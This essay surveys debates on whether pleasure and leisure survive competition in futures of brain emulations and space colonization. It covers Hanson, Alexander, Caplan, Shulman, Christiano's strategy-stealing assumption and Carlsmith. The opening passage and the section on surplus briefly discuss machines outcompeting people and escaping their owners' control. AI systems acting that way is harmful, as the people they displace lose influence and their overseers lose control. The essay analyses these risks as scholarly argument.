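The scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require emulations or edited motives, and people in it may have more pleasure than ever. AI could supply endless entertainment, affectionate companions and drugs that make people feel good. But people lose influence over where resources go. In the worst case, machines outbid them for land and energy, and someone might be able to afford a lifetime of virtual adventures but not enough food. Bostrom's drudges, by contrast, can pay for their upkeep but not for play.

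*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. AI development relies on power grids, chip factories and stable governments. If mass unemployment caused enough unrest to disrupt these, people might regain some influence before machines could do without them. But the incentive to replace people would still exist when development resumed, unless they had used the interruption to agree on limits.

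## Hanson, 2016: The Age of Em and its critics

Most writers who took up Hanson's 1994 copying model thought it led to disaster. Hanson (2016) returned to the model at book length in *The Age of Em* and described a world he thought most of its inhabitants would be glad to live in. The book covers the cities, firms, marriages and working hours of an economy run by emulations, or ems. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he says he wanted to forecast what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent it.

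### Copying without redesign

The book assumes that engineers can copy a brain and run the copy faster or slower, but understand it too poorly to reorganize it. They can make only a limited set of small changes, which Hanson calls tweaks. In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a talk that previewed the book, Hanson (2012) compared an em to "a big opaque black box" that an employer can use or not use. Under this assumption, nobody can take out the part that handles music and put it to work by itself, or merge two copies whose lives have diverged. Hanson applied the assumption only to an early era and did not rule out such changes later.

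Under this premise, human pleasures are much more likely to survive. An employer who wants a brilliant engineer has to take the rest of her too, including her need for friends and her habit of falling in love. If she works badly when she is lonely, the employer has a reason to give her companions. In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, the employer could buy her engineering skill without her loneliness.

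Hanson thought ems were unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, and more likely to become less inclined toward art, sex or parenting. He expected the most entrenched features of human minds to last longest, such as those that support social life and those humans share with most mammals.

### Wages near the cost of hardware

As in Hanson's 1994 argument, wages fall because employers can fill any well-paid job with more copies. Hanson estimated that once about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and about 1,000 useful tweaks exist, almost all wages will be within a factor of four of what it costs to rent an em's hardware and utilities. Brilliant ems will earn little extra, because they cost no more to copy than mediocre ones. In an example from the book that Econlib quotes, employers now hire fewer lawyers than janitors because lawyers cost more, but an em economy would hire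 more lawyers and fewer janitors.

The factor of four leaves some time for rest. In an invented example, an em costs $1 an hour to run, day and night, and has no other expenses.

| Wage per hour of work | Hours of work needed per day |
|---|---|
| $4 | 6 |
| $2 | 12 |
| $1.50 | 16 |
| $1 | 24 |

Hanson estimates that ems would work about 12 hours per subjective day (a day as the em experiences it). At a wage of $2 an hour, that would pay for their hardware. If rivals could do equally good work with less rest, they could accept $1.50, and the others would have to work 16 hours or lose their jobs. Competition would stop reducing rest only when further cuts made ems less productive.

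Twelve hours a day comes to 84 hours a week, or 72 with one day off. People have worked almost that much before. Hanson writes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany averaged 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

### A few hundred originals

Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan. In the book, the 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages. In the 2012 talk, and later on The Jim Rutt Show, he expected most ems to be copies of only a few hundred people. Even 1,000 out of seven billion is one in seven million, and Hanson compared typical ems to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists. He predicted, based on what goes with productivity today, that ems would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, married, religious and good at getting up early.

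Going by this list, selection for productivity doesn't favor joyless people, since married and sociable people presumably care about more than work. But the list describes people who do well in today's economy, where they can choose their employer and go home in the evening.

### Leisure, love and happiness

Short-lived copies of ems, called spurs, do most of the work. An em makes a spur at the start of a workday, and the spur ends or retires when it finishes its task, often after about an hour. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three because they don't need to rest, but what they learn is lost.

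In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who starts each day as a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy has the rest of the day off, so he remembers a life of two-hour workdays. But the copies together live through 2,022 hours a day, of which 2,000 are work, so only about 1% of the plumber's experience is leisure or sleep. This method, which Shulman's superorganisms also used, makes an em's memories a poor guide to how much leisure ems have.

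Hanson expected ems to spend their free time in beautiful virtual worlds but work in plainer offices that wouldn't distract them. He also expected automation to make most jobs "at least modestly mentally challenging", in a passage that his fellow economist Caplan quoted. If Hanson is right, the endless drudgery Bostrom described would be rare.

Copying complicates romance between ems, because one partner might have many more copies than the other. Hanson expected employers to solve this by copying whole teams, so that friends and lovers would start work together and retire together. Ems who found no partner could turn to "open-source" lovers, whom anyone may copy. Some ems might suppress their sexuality, since they don't need it to reproduce, but Hanson expected most demand for sex and lasting relationships to survive, even though children would be rare.

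The prospects for art are mixed. Ems would show off less than people do, because they are poorer and already know each other's clans. This weakens one of the reasons Bostrom considered for art to survive. But music might survive because Hanson thought that poor, hard-working ems would return to religion and ritual, perhaps with more group singing. He also expected overworked teams to swear and tease each other, as people in stressful jobs do now.

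Eventually an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, and it retires. The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a worker who ran at 1,000 times human speed can retire to human speed for a thousandth of the price. Play is therefore cheapest in retirement. But Hanson expected the whole era to last only a year or two of human time, so a retiree at human speed would experience only that much of it. He did not try to forecast what would happen to retirees after that.

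Ordinary humans would have the most leisure. As in Hanson's 1994 scenario, they would live on their investments, which would grow with an economy that doubled about once a month. Caplan doubted that they could keep this wealth. Suppose each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing it. If 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40%, the figure Caplan gave. Hanson answered that he had offered people "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee.

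Hanson expected most ems to be happy too, partly because productive people today tend to be happier. The call center studies suggest this link may not hold in every job.

### Would minds stay unedited?

In his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, Alexander accepted most of Hanson's economics but doubted that minds would stay human for long. He compared tweaking a brain to changing the background color of a web page, which people can usually do by trial and error without understanding the code. Researchers would also learn much faster than today, because they could test and restore copies as Shulman had described. Simulated drugs could act on one small region of the brain, and there would be no body for them to harm.

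The book suggests that ems might suppress their sexuality with a tweak like reversible castration. Alexander replied that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expected ems to adopt it almost immediately. Two other changes worried him more. Employers could keep every worker on a simulated stimulant, so an em's mind could never wander while it worked. They could also control its reward center, the part of the brain that makes an experience feel good and worth repeating. Alexander thought this would be worse than slavery, because such an em might never want anything except to do its current task. Bostrom had raised a similar possibility with his adjustable moods.

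None of these changes requires redesigning a brain. Alexander's scenario needs only a few of the thousand useful tweaks that Hanson's premise allows for, provided those few are powerful.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human behavior is. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who think only about their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do. All these traits evolved because they once made people more competitive, so Hanson expected employers to adapt them before discarding them.

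Hanson's points about breaks and wandering minds don't fit well with his account of spurs. If a break refreshes a worker, one em can take the break and then make a thousand spurs. A wandering mind may be valuable during a long project, but it has little time to discover anything in a task that lasts an hour. His reply is therefore a much stronger reason to expect inner lives to survive among managers and designers than among the spurs who do most of the work.

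Hanson also used Alexander as an example. Alexander worked full-time as a psychiatrist and still wrote long essays, and Hanson thought an em economy would want many copies of someone like him, more or less unchanged. But a clinic that copied Alexander would be paying for psychiatry. If the essays took up working hours without making him a better psychiatrist, they would be among the frills Hanson expected uploads to give up.

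A reader of Hanson's reply described how profitable editing could be. If a tweaked em did the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over an industry, and the researchers who found the tweak might collect 5% of the copies' wages. Such rewards would attract more researchers, who would have plenty of time, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through 1,000 years in one human year. Hanson said he was offering no long-term assurances and only found it hard to believe that thoughtless workers would be the most productive in the early em era. He and Alexander disagree mainly about how soon and how far editing would go.

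They also disagree about what would be lost, and better forecasts of productivity would not resolve this. Hanson accused Alexander of seeing value only in leisure, although many of the people society most admires are workaholics. Alexander had admitted that a utilitarian could hardly object to ems who are happy to work 18 hours a day, but he wanted to defend his own values anyway, even if they were "provincial and arbitrary".

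Like the 1994 essay, the book assumes that ems arrive before other software can match human workers. Hanson expected such software to be less than halfway to human ability by then. Alexander objected that engineers usually build something new before they can copy biology, as when they made cars without first making artificial muscles. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, which supports his objection.

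### Caplan's docile workaholics

Bryan Caplan's objection would apply even if nobody edited a mind. Caplan pointed out that Hanson predicts how ems will behave from how people usually behave, while expecting employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. He asked why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint and have almost no personal life. If they did, much of what the book says about love, friendship and politics would not apply to the ems.

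Caplan also expected owners to use fear. Hanson argued that employers rarely hurt their workers today because pain is a poor motivator. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and fear of execution made them work hard to build a bomb quickly.

In *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, Caplan argued that copying would make threats more effective. Without copies, an owner who threatens to kill everyone below the 90th percentile has to kill 90% of the workers, including many who did their best. With copies, the owner can find out what a worker can do. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a few dozen copies of one lawyer draft 50 pages a day under threat of death. Any other copy that drafts only 40 could probably have done more, so the owner can demand 50 from all of them and will seldom have to carry out the threat.

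In July 2016, Caplan concluded that most ems would effectively be slaves "with little human personality". He thought the law would not protect them, because people feel little sympathy for anything that isn't human. In *Robin's Turing Test*, he added that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend anything on frightening them. This weakens his prediction about pain, since owners with sufficiently docile workers would rarely need to hurt them. Caplan doesn't believe ems would be conscious, so he would welcome this outcome, which would make humans rich and safe.

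Hanson replied that threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine physical work, and that employers use other incentives for work that requires creativity or persuasion. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by torture. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson also pointed out that the first scans would destroy the original brain. Unless they were killed against their will, the first people scanned would therefore have to expect good treatment before they agreed. This would give them some bargaining power beforehand, but it would not protect their copies if an owner later broke the agreement.

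Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book to see how much depended on docile ems. Caplan judged about 80% of it wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set aside four of Caplan's 23 quotations and counted disagreement on 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 depended on ems being robot-like, and without that premise the disagreement rate would drop to just under a third.

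The audit shows how much Caplan's premise matters, but not whether it is true. Both economists agree that competition would favor the most productive combination of people, tweaks and training. When Hanson asked for evidence that robot-like workers are the most productive in modern jobs, Caplan referred him to research on the economics of slavery. Hanson found no support for the claim there. But Caplan did find a gap in Hanson's evidence, which comes mostly from workers who are free to quit.

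Much depends on whether the best workers can also be docile. Suppose that one person in 100 is as docile as Caplan imagines. If docility is unrelated to ability, owners can still choose from 70 million people, and the best of them will probably be nearly as good as the best of seven billion. If the best workers succeed partly because they are stubborn or ambitious, owners who insist on docility will give up much more ability. Hanson's view is more plausible for jobs that require initiative, and Caplan's for tasks that an owner can specify exactly and whose results the owner can measure, which could include many one-hour tasks for spurs.

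Like Bostrom's drudges, Caplan's workers might still love their work, if they are conscious.

### The dream time

Hanson had already argued that the comforts of the present are temporary in his 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time*, which he quoted at length in 2024. He wrote that our distant ancestors and distant descendants are more like each other than like people today. Both live close to subsistence in fragmented, slowly changing worlds, and most of what they do helps them survive and reproduce. People in rich countries can live long and happily while acting on false beliefs and "non-adaptive values", because wealth protects them from their mistakes. His examples include small families, and like Bostrom he pointed to the Hutterites as an exception.

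First Things' *The Delusional Future of Free Association* reproduces the end of the essay, where Hanson suggests that descendants may remember this period mainly for a few choices that permanently changed what they could do, such as choices about nuclear weapons or robots. He feared that people's delusions would influence those choices.

The essay predicts the end of habits that reduce survival or reproduction, not the end of enjoyment. One of its examples is spending vast sums on medicine that doesn't make people healthier, which people could give up without losing any pleasure. *The Age of Em* also suggests that some pleasures would fare better than others. Its ems care less than people do about travel, leisure and variety, but they may sing together more.

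### Cultural drift

In recent years, Hanson has worried that there is too little selection, a problem he calls cultural drift. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he said that cultural drift scared him. In a podcast interview with Ivan, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he explained at greater length that whether a society's customs stay useful depends on how many separate cultures exist, how severely they suffer for bad customs, how fast conditions change, and how fast the cultures change.

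According to Hanson, the world in 1700 had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of about a thousand people each. Peasants tried to change their cultures as little as possible, and a culture that adopted harmful customs could disappear in the next war or famine. Governments later merged these cultures into at most a few hundred national ones, and elites around the world now share what he calls a monoculture. Wealth protects this monoculture from the effects of its mistakes, and its members celebrate people who change it.

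As an invented example, suppose every culture has a 10% chance per century of adopting a ruinous custom. Out of 100,000 cultures, about 90,000 will avoid doing so in one century and can take over the land the others lose. A single world culture has a 90% chance of surviving one century, but only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of surviving ten.

Hanson's main example of a harmful change is falling birth rates. He expects innovation to stop if the population shrinks, which would presumably delay emulation too. In The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), he predicted that the present civilization would soon peak and then fall, as Rome did.

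Hanson told The Generalist that people are naturally lazy, and that cultural selection favored "those who worked instead of playing". If so, weak selection is one reason people can play as much as they do now, and strengthening it to cure the cultural drift he worries about would threaten play again. Drift itself could increase or reduce play. Hanson lists longer schooling and more attention from parents among the causes of low birth rates, and neither obviously leaves more time for fun.

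The em economy would not clearly solve the problem either. Competition among ems would quickly remove unproductive customs, but most workers would belong to about 1,000 clans in a few large cities, far less variety than Hanson sees in the peasant world of 1700. In 2024, Hanson wrote about the dream time essay and admitted that he had not thought enough about how hard and painful it might be to bring strong selection back.

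## The reply that agents who value enjoyment can compete as hard

The players in the opening example lost ground because they spent time on games while the toilers worked. In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading* (2012), Shulman argued that an agent who ultimately wants enjoyment can postpone it, gathering resources and expanding almost exactly as a fitness-maximizer does until the competition is over. This is the most general answer to Hanson's and Bostrom's scenarios, because Shulman accepted that competition may be fierce and denied only that agents who value enjoyment must be worse at it.

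### Expanding first

Shulman imagines two neighboring civilizations that start colonizing an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe needs software, star maps and a huge library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction to start creating happy lives when colonization ends might increase that total by a billionth.

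Shulman suggests that the instruction might slow the Eudaimonians by a trillionth, since data would make up only a small part of a probe's mass. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the time the Locusts had traveled ten billion light-years. Meteorite impacts and the uneven spacing of stars would matter far more.

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end while the gap between faster and slower probes is still tiny. In an endless universe without this limit, even a difference of a trillionth in speed would eventually decide the race, because the faster probes would surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them. Bostrom had expected fitness-maximizers to reach unclaimed territory first because he assumed they were more efficient. Shulman's estimate suggests that agents who can wait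 for enjoyment would be almost as efficient.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether agents delay enjoyment. Three groups start with equal resources, which grow by 10% per cycle. Maximizers reinvest everything. Steady enjoyers spend 1% of their resources on enjoyment each cycle. Savers reinvest everything until expansion ends and then spend it all on enjoyment, but their instruction to do so uses up a billionth of their resources per cycle. For every 100 units the maximizers own after n cycles, the steady enjoyers own 100 × 0.99^n.

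| Cycles until expansion ends | Steady enjoyers' resources (maximizers = 100) | Savers' resources (maximizers = 100) | Savers' total enjoyment, as a multiple of steady enjoyers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 99.99999 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 0.7 | 99.99995 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 99.9999 | about 20,600 |

The last column includes everything the steady enjoyers spent along the way, as well as what they have left at the end.

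The table leaves out the hardship behind the savers' success. If each cycle is a working life, a thousand generations may live like the drudges Bostrom described so that their successors can enjoy themselves. One reader also worried that a probe running out of energy between stars might feel as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes would consist largely of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, so their experiences would matter little compared with those of the people who came later.

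Another reader, apparently Hanson, agreed that the strategy could work for a civilization that controlled much of the early frontier, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is easier than finding a human with that much patience.

### Do pleasure and pain cost the same?

How good the outcome would be depends partly on how much pleasure the savers can get from their resources. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considered future computers that could run nervous systems on very little energy. He used "hedonium" for hardware that produces as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and "dolorium" for the pain equivalent. By default, he expected that a joule of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium* credits him with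 introducing the term "hedonium".

This matters if the Locusts' part of the universe contains suffering. Suppose half of all resources produce pleasure and half produce pain, both as efficiently as possible. If Shulman is right, a strict hedonist would call the result neutral. If a joule could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, the Eudaimonians would need about 91% of all resources for total pleasure to equal total pain.

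The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) objected that nobody has said what a unit of pleasure or pain is. He compared the question to asking whether a joule could produce more fear or more pride. One proposal is to count the smallest differences a person can notice, but it is unclear what that would mean for a fish, let alone for hardware designed to maximize the count. Knutsson added that machines for producing pain might be easier to build than machines for producing pleasure, even if both used energy equally well. Equal totals would also allow the worst pain to be far more intense than the best pleasure.

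Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* questions the symmetry more directly. If people mainly act to relieve needs and desires, there may be nothing better than complete contentment, and so no pleasure to match the worst suffering. This doesn't change how fast the Eudaimonians can expand, but it does affect whether half the universe would be enough for them, since Shulman had suggested that an even split could be half as good as having everything.

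### Selection for patience

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *Why might the future be good* (2013). He disputed the common view that evolution favors selfishness, arguing that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reason to survive and acquire resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves.

Christiano gave two reasons why it hasn't been obvious in the past that agents who value enjoyment can compete as hard as others. One is that evolution had to work through motivational proxies, because animals rarely plan backward from distant goals. The other is that people can't pass on their values reliably, even through institutions. For example, as a charitable foundation hires new staff, its values gradually become those of the people available for hire.

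Christiano expected that if minds could choose their successors' values, selection would favor patience. Patient investors end up with more money, and people who care about politics a century from now will use their influence to shape it instead of to win today. In a thousand years, the most influential values would be those of people who now care about what happens then. He thought these long-term values were mostly altruistic, so his median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

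However, patience doesn't guarantee enjoyment. Christiano accepted that the future might be full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy, and that self-interest would give them no reason to change. He doubted that any law of nature makes productive people happy, so he relied on altruists to create happiness deliberately. He thought they might account for most of the future's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources.

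In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether people would manage to build minds with stable values before too much more evolution took place, and whether such minds would be efficient enough to survive. Christiano admitted that he had not addressed how values might change during the transition to machine intelligence. He put the chance of handling it well above 50%, but not at 90%.

He was also fairly confident about what people would want after reflection. He guessed that, by his standards, a compromise among humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, but probably not a thousand times worse. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, treats this as much less certain. It compares a mostly great future to an island that an expedition is trying to reach. An earlier essay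 in the series had argued that the island is small and far away, so patient people would have to steer toward it on purpose, or at least some of them would have to find it and strike a deal with the rest.

### Stealing a rival's strategy

Christiano named the general argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The name comes from a proof about games such as tic-tac-toe, where an extra move never hurts the player who makes it. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so no such strategy exists.

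In competition between minds, the assumption is that whatever one agent does to gain influence, another can copy for its own purposes. Suppose 100 groups start with equal resources, and 99 value enjoyment while one wants only paperclips. If all 100 use the same methods to compete for a fixed total, each should expect about 1% of it, so the groups that value enjoyment should together expect about 99%.

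Christiano was mainly thinking of people who rely on AI systems to compete for them, and he discussed many ways the assumption could fail. Wei Dai objected that a system that respects its users' mistakes will lose to one that doesn't. One such mistake, he said, is failing to understand a rival's complicated strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that users would not have to understand the strategy, because they could ask the system to acquire influence for them to use later however they wanted.

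Both versions of the reply assume that agents can copy their values reliably and are patient enough to wait. They also assume that competition will end, or at least leave a surplus, and that agents who care about something besides winning can use every useful strategy.

### Copying values reliably

Postponing enjoyment makes drift much less dangerous. Suppose one colony in a million loses its interest in enjoyment. Among the steady enjoyers, that colony grows faster because it stops devoting 1% to enjoyment, and after about 1,375 cycles its descendants own as much as all the others together. Among the savers, it gains almost nothing, because every colony is already reinvesting everything. Even if one more colony in a million lost interest in every cycle, only about 0.1% would have done so after 1,000 cycles.

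Shulman and Bostrom both expected copying errors to be extremely rare. Bostrom also suggested storing backups in distant places to protect uploads from accidents. But accurate copying and backups would not prevent the changes Bostrom expected from learning and enhancement. Selection would also not preserve a wish that no one acts on for billions of years, because it gives its owner no advantage in the meantime.

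The instruction could also fail even if it survived unchanged, because the colonists who finally carried it out might no longer agree on what a happy life is. Shulman suggested telling the probes to obey later orders, which would travel behind the frontier. The Eudaimonians could then correct a misunderstanding, but anyone who learned to forge their orders could take control of the colonies.

Bostrom suggested that a singleton delay large-scale colonization until it knew how to keep its colonies loyal. The Eudaimonians would lose territory to nearby Locusts if they waited.

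### Waiting long enough

The savers need far more patience than any human investor. The territory inside an expanding sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so after a billion years of expansion at nearly the speed of light, it grows by only about three billionths a year. Someone who valued next year's enjoyment even 1% less than this year's would have stopped waiting long before then.

Agents with enough patience have the opposite problem. As long as resources grow by 10% per cycle, waiting one more cycle brings 10% more enjoyment. If the growth never ended, a perfectly patient agent would never start to enjoy anything and would behave just like a maximizer.

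Savers might also come to love saving for its own sake, as people came to love sugar. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who examined these arguments in a July 2025 talk, suspects that competition encourages this change, because an agent who values power for its own sake may have an advantage over one who values it only as a means. A civilization that changed in this way might keep expanding as planned and then not want to stop.

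### A surplus that nobody steals

Cosmic expansion would end a race for galaxies but not competition for jobs. A copy of Carla that earns just enough to pay for its hardware can't save anything, so it can't postpone enjoyment. The reply therefore works for agents with capital, such as a civilization with its own star systems or the people who lend to uploads, but not for most workers in the economies Hanson and Bostrom describe.

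Carlsmith separates three things that human workers usually combine: the labor, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the labor, the parents supply the values, and the children are what the parents value. Machines that enjoy nothing could likewise compete on behalf of people who value enjoyment. The surplus then depends on whether the owners can keep control of the machines, and losing that control is one form of the theft that worries Bostrom.

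The savers would also be easy to rob after the race if they turned their star systems over to music and friendship while their neighbors kept building weapons. Shulman replied to a reader that interstellar distances are large, and that a civilization in danger could at least use its resources quickly. Using them quickly would be wasteful, since a computer could do more with the same energy if it waited trillions of years for the universe to cool. The fear of theft could therefore reduce the amount of enjoyment even if no one attacked.

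A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave an 80% chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and estimated that unrestricted competition with Locusts would therefore lose only about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised at how confident people are about this. If attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians will have to match their neighbors' weapons for as long as the neighbors exist, and it might never be safe to stop.

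### Strategies closed to agents who care

A critic of the strategy-stealing assumption gave an example in which two rivals, A and B, have identical weapons but one gives in. Only one can win. B cares only about winning, which it values at 3. A also values its own victory at 3, but it would value B's victory at 2, because B's future would still contain much of what A wants. If both are destroyed, each gets 0.

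A can attack, wait or surrender. If A waits, B has the same choice, and if B waits too, each has a 50% chance of winning. An attack gives the attacker a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both sides. For B, attacking is worth 0.6 × 3, or 1.8, and waiting is worth 1.5, so B will attack if it gets the chance. A therefore faces these choices:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
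|---|---|---|
| Attack | 60% chance that A wins | 1.8 |
| Wait | B attacks, with a 60% chance that B wins | 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders. It could have used B's strategy, but it cares too much about avoiding destruction. If A had seen no value in B's victory, it would have attacked. The handicap is therefore greatest against rivals whose future would be nearly as good as A's own, and disappears against Locusts whose future A considers worthless.

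Carlsmith lists other possible disadvantages. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal, or may have fragile humans to protect. They may use more resources to keep their values from drifting, or take time to reflect while others act. The most competitive way to run a society might also involve suffering or tyranny. An agent who values enjoyment could copy these methods, but only by causing some of the harm it wants to prevent.

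### Rivals who want only to grow

Most races waste resources that every participant would prefer to keep, so all of them would gain from agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith is optimistic that advanced minds could often reach such an agreement. He considers Locusts, which want only to keep growing, a different problem, and he thinks Alexander's essay on Moloch doesn't separate the two clearly enough. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to stop burning galaxies for speed, because it needs resources left to make them from, but a Locust has no such reason.

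A small model, which a commenter proposed in a later discussion, makes the difference clearer. Two civilizations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second of the same size. Each wins a share of the second galaxy equal to its share of the total spending on the race. If the Eudaimonians spend c and their rivals spend d, the Eudaimonians end up with:

resources = (0.5 − c) + c / (c + d)

The commenter solved this for two civilizations that both want resources to use. The table's other rows extend the model to an agreement and to Locusts, who spend everything they have.

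| Situation | Eudaimonians spend | Eudaimonians end up with |
|---|---|---|
| Similar rivals who agree not to race | almost 0 | 1.00 |
| Similar rivals without an agreement | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Locusts, if the Eudaimonians choose the best response | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Locusts, if the Eudaimonians match their spending | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Eudaimonians can keep up with the Locusts, but only by using up what they wanted to enjoy. They do better by letting the Locusts take 71% of the second galaxy. If there were a third galaxy to compete for, the Locusts would start that race with more resources.

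The loss would be much smaller if extra spending brought little advantage, and physics gives some reason to expect that. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. Over a billion light-years, the faster probe arrives about nine million years earlier. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% more than triples the energy again but saves only about 0.9 million more years. However, a civilization could also spend the energy on more probes or on warships, and participants in the same discussion disagreed about how much that would help.

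Shulman had expected the Eudaimonians to burn resources too, as long as this gained them enough territory. As the universe filled up, they would cut back and keep the last systems they reached. He expected Locusts behind the frontier to continue burning whole solar systems for a tiny chance of catching up. He thought the Eudaimonians would still reach about as much territory as the Locusts, but in the model they reach less.

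Carlsmith concluded that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. He admitted that choosing Locusts as the rival makes this easier to argue, since they want exactly what wins the competition, and that it is unclear whether anyone would create them. He still thinks that the best futures would require considerable limits on competition, at least against agents like Locusts. Such limits risk oppression, as Bostrom had conceded, and Carlsmith calls the control needed to enforce them frightening. They would also not stop Locusts that had already arisen elsewhere in the universe, though he guesses that no other civilization is close enough to meet.

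He also questioned whether a universe of Locusts would be worthless. They would have to be intelligent enough to build spaceships and solve new problems, and constant competition might keep them diverse. In Forethought's November 2025 interview *Consciousness and competition*, he introduced moral status with an example he attributed to a book by Jeff Sebo. Kicking someone's car is wrong because it harms the owner, but kicking a stray dog for fun is wrong even if it has no owner. Carlsmith thinks any sufficiently sophisticated mind that can reflect on itself may be conscious, in which case Locusts would matter in the way the dog does. He was less hopeful that they would feel pleasure.
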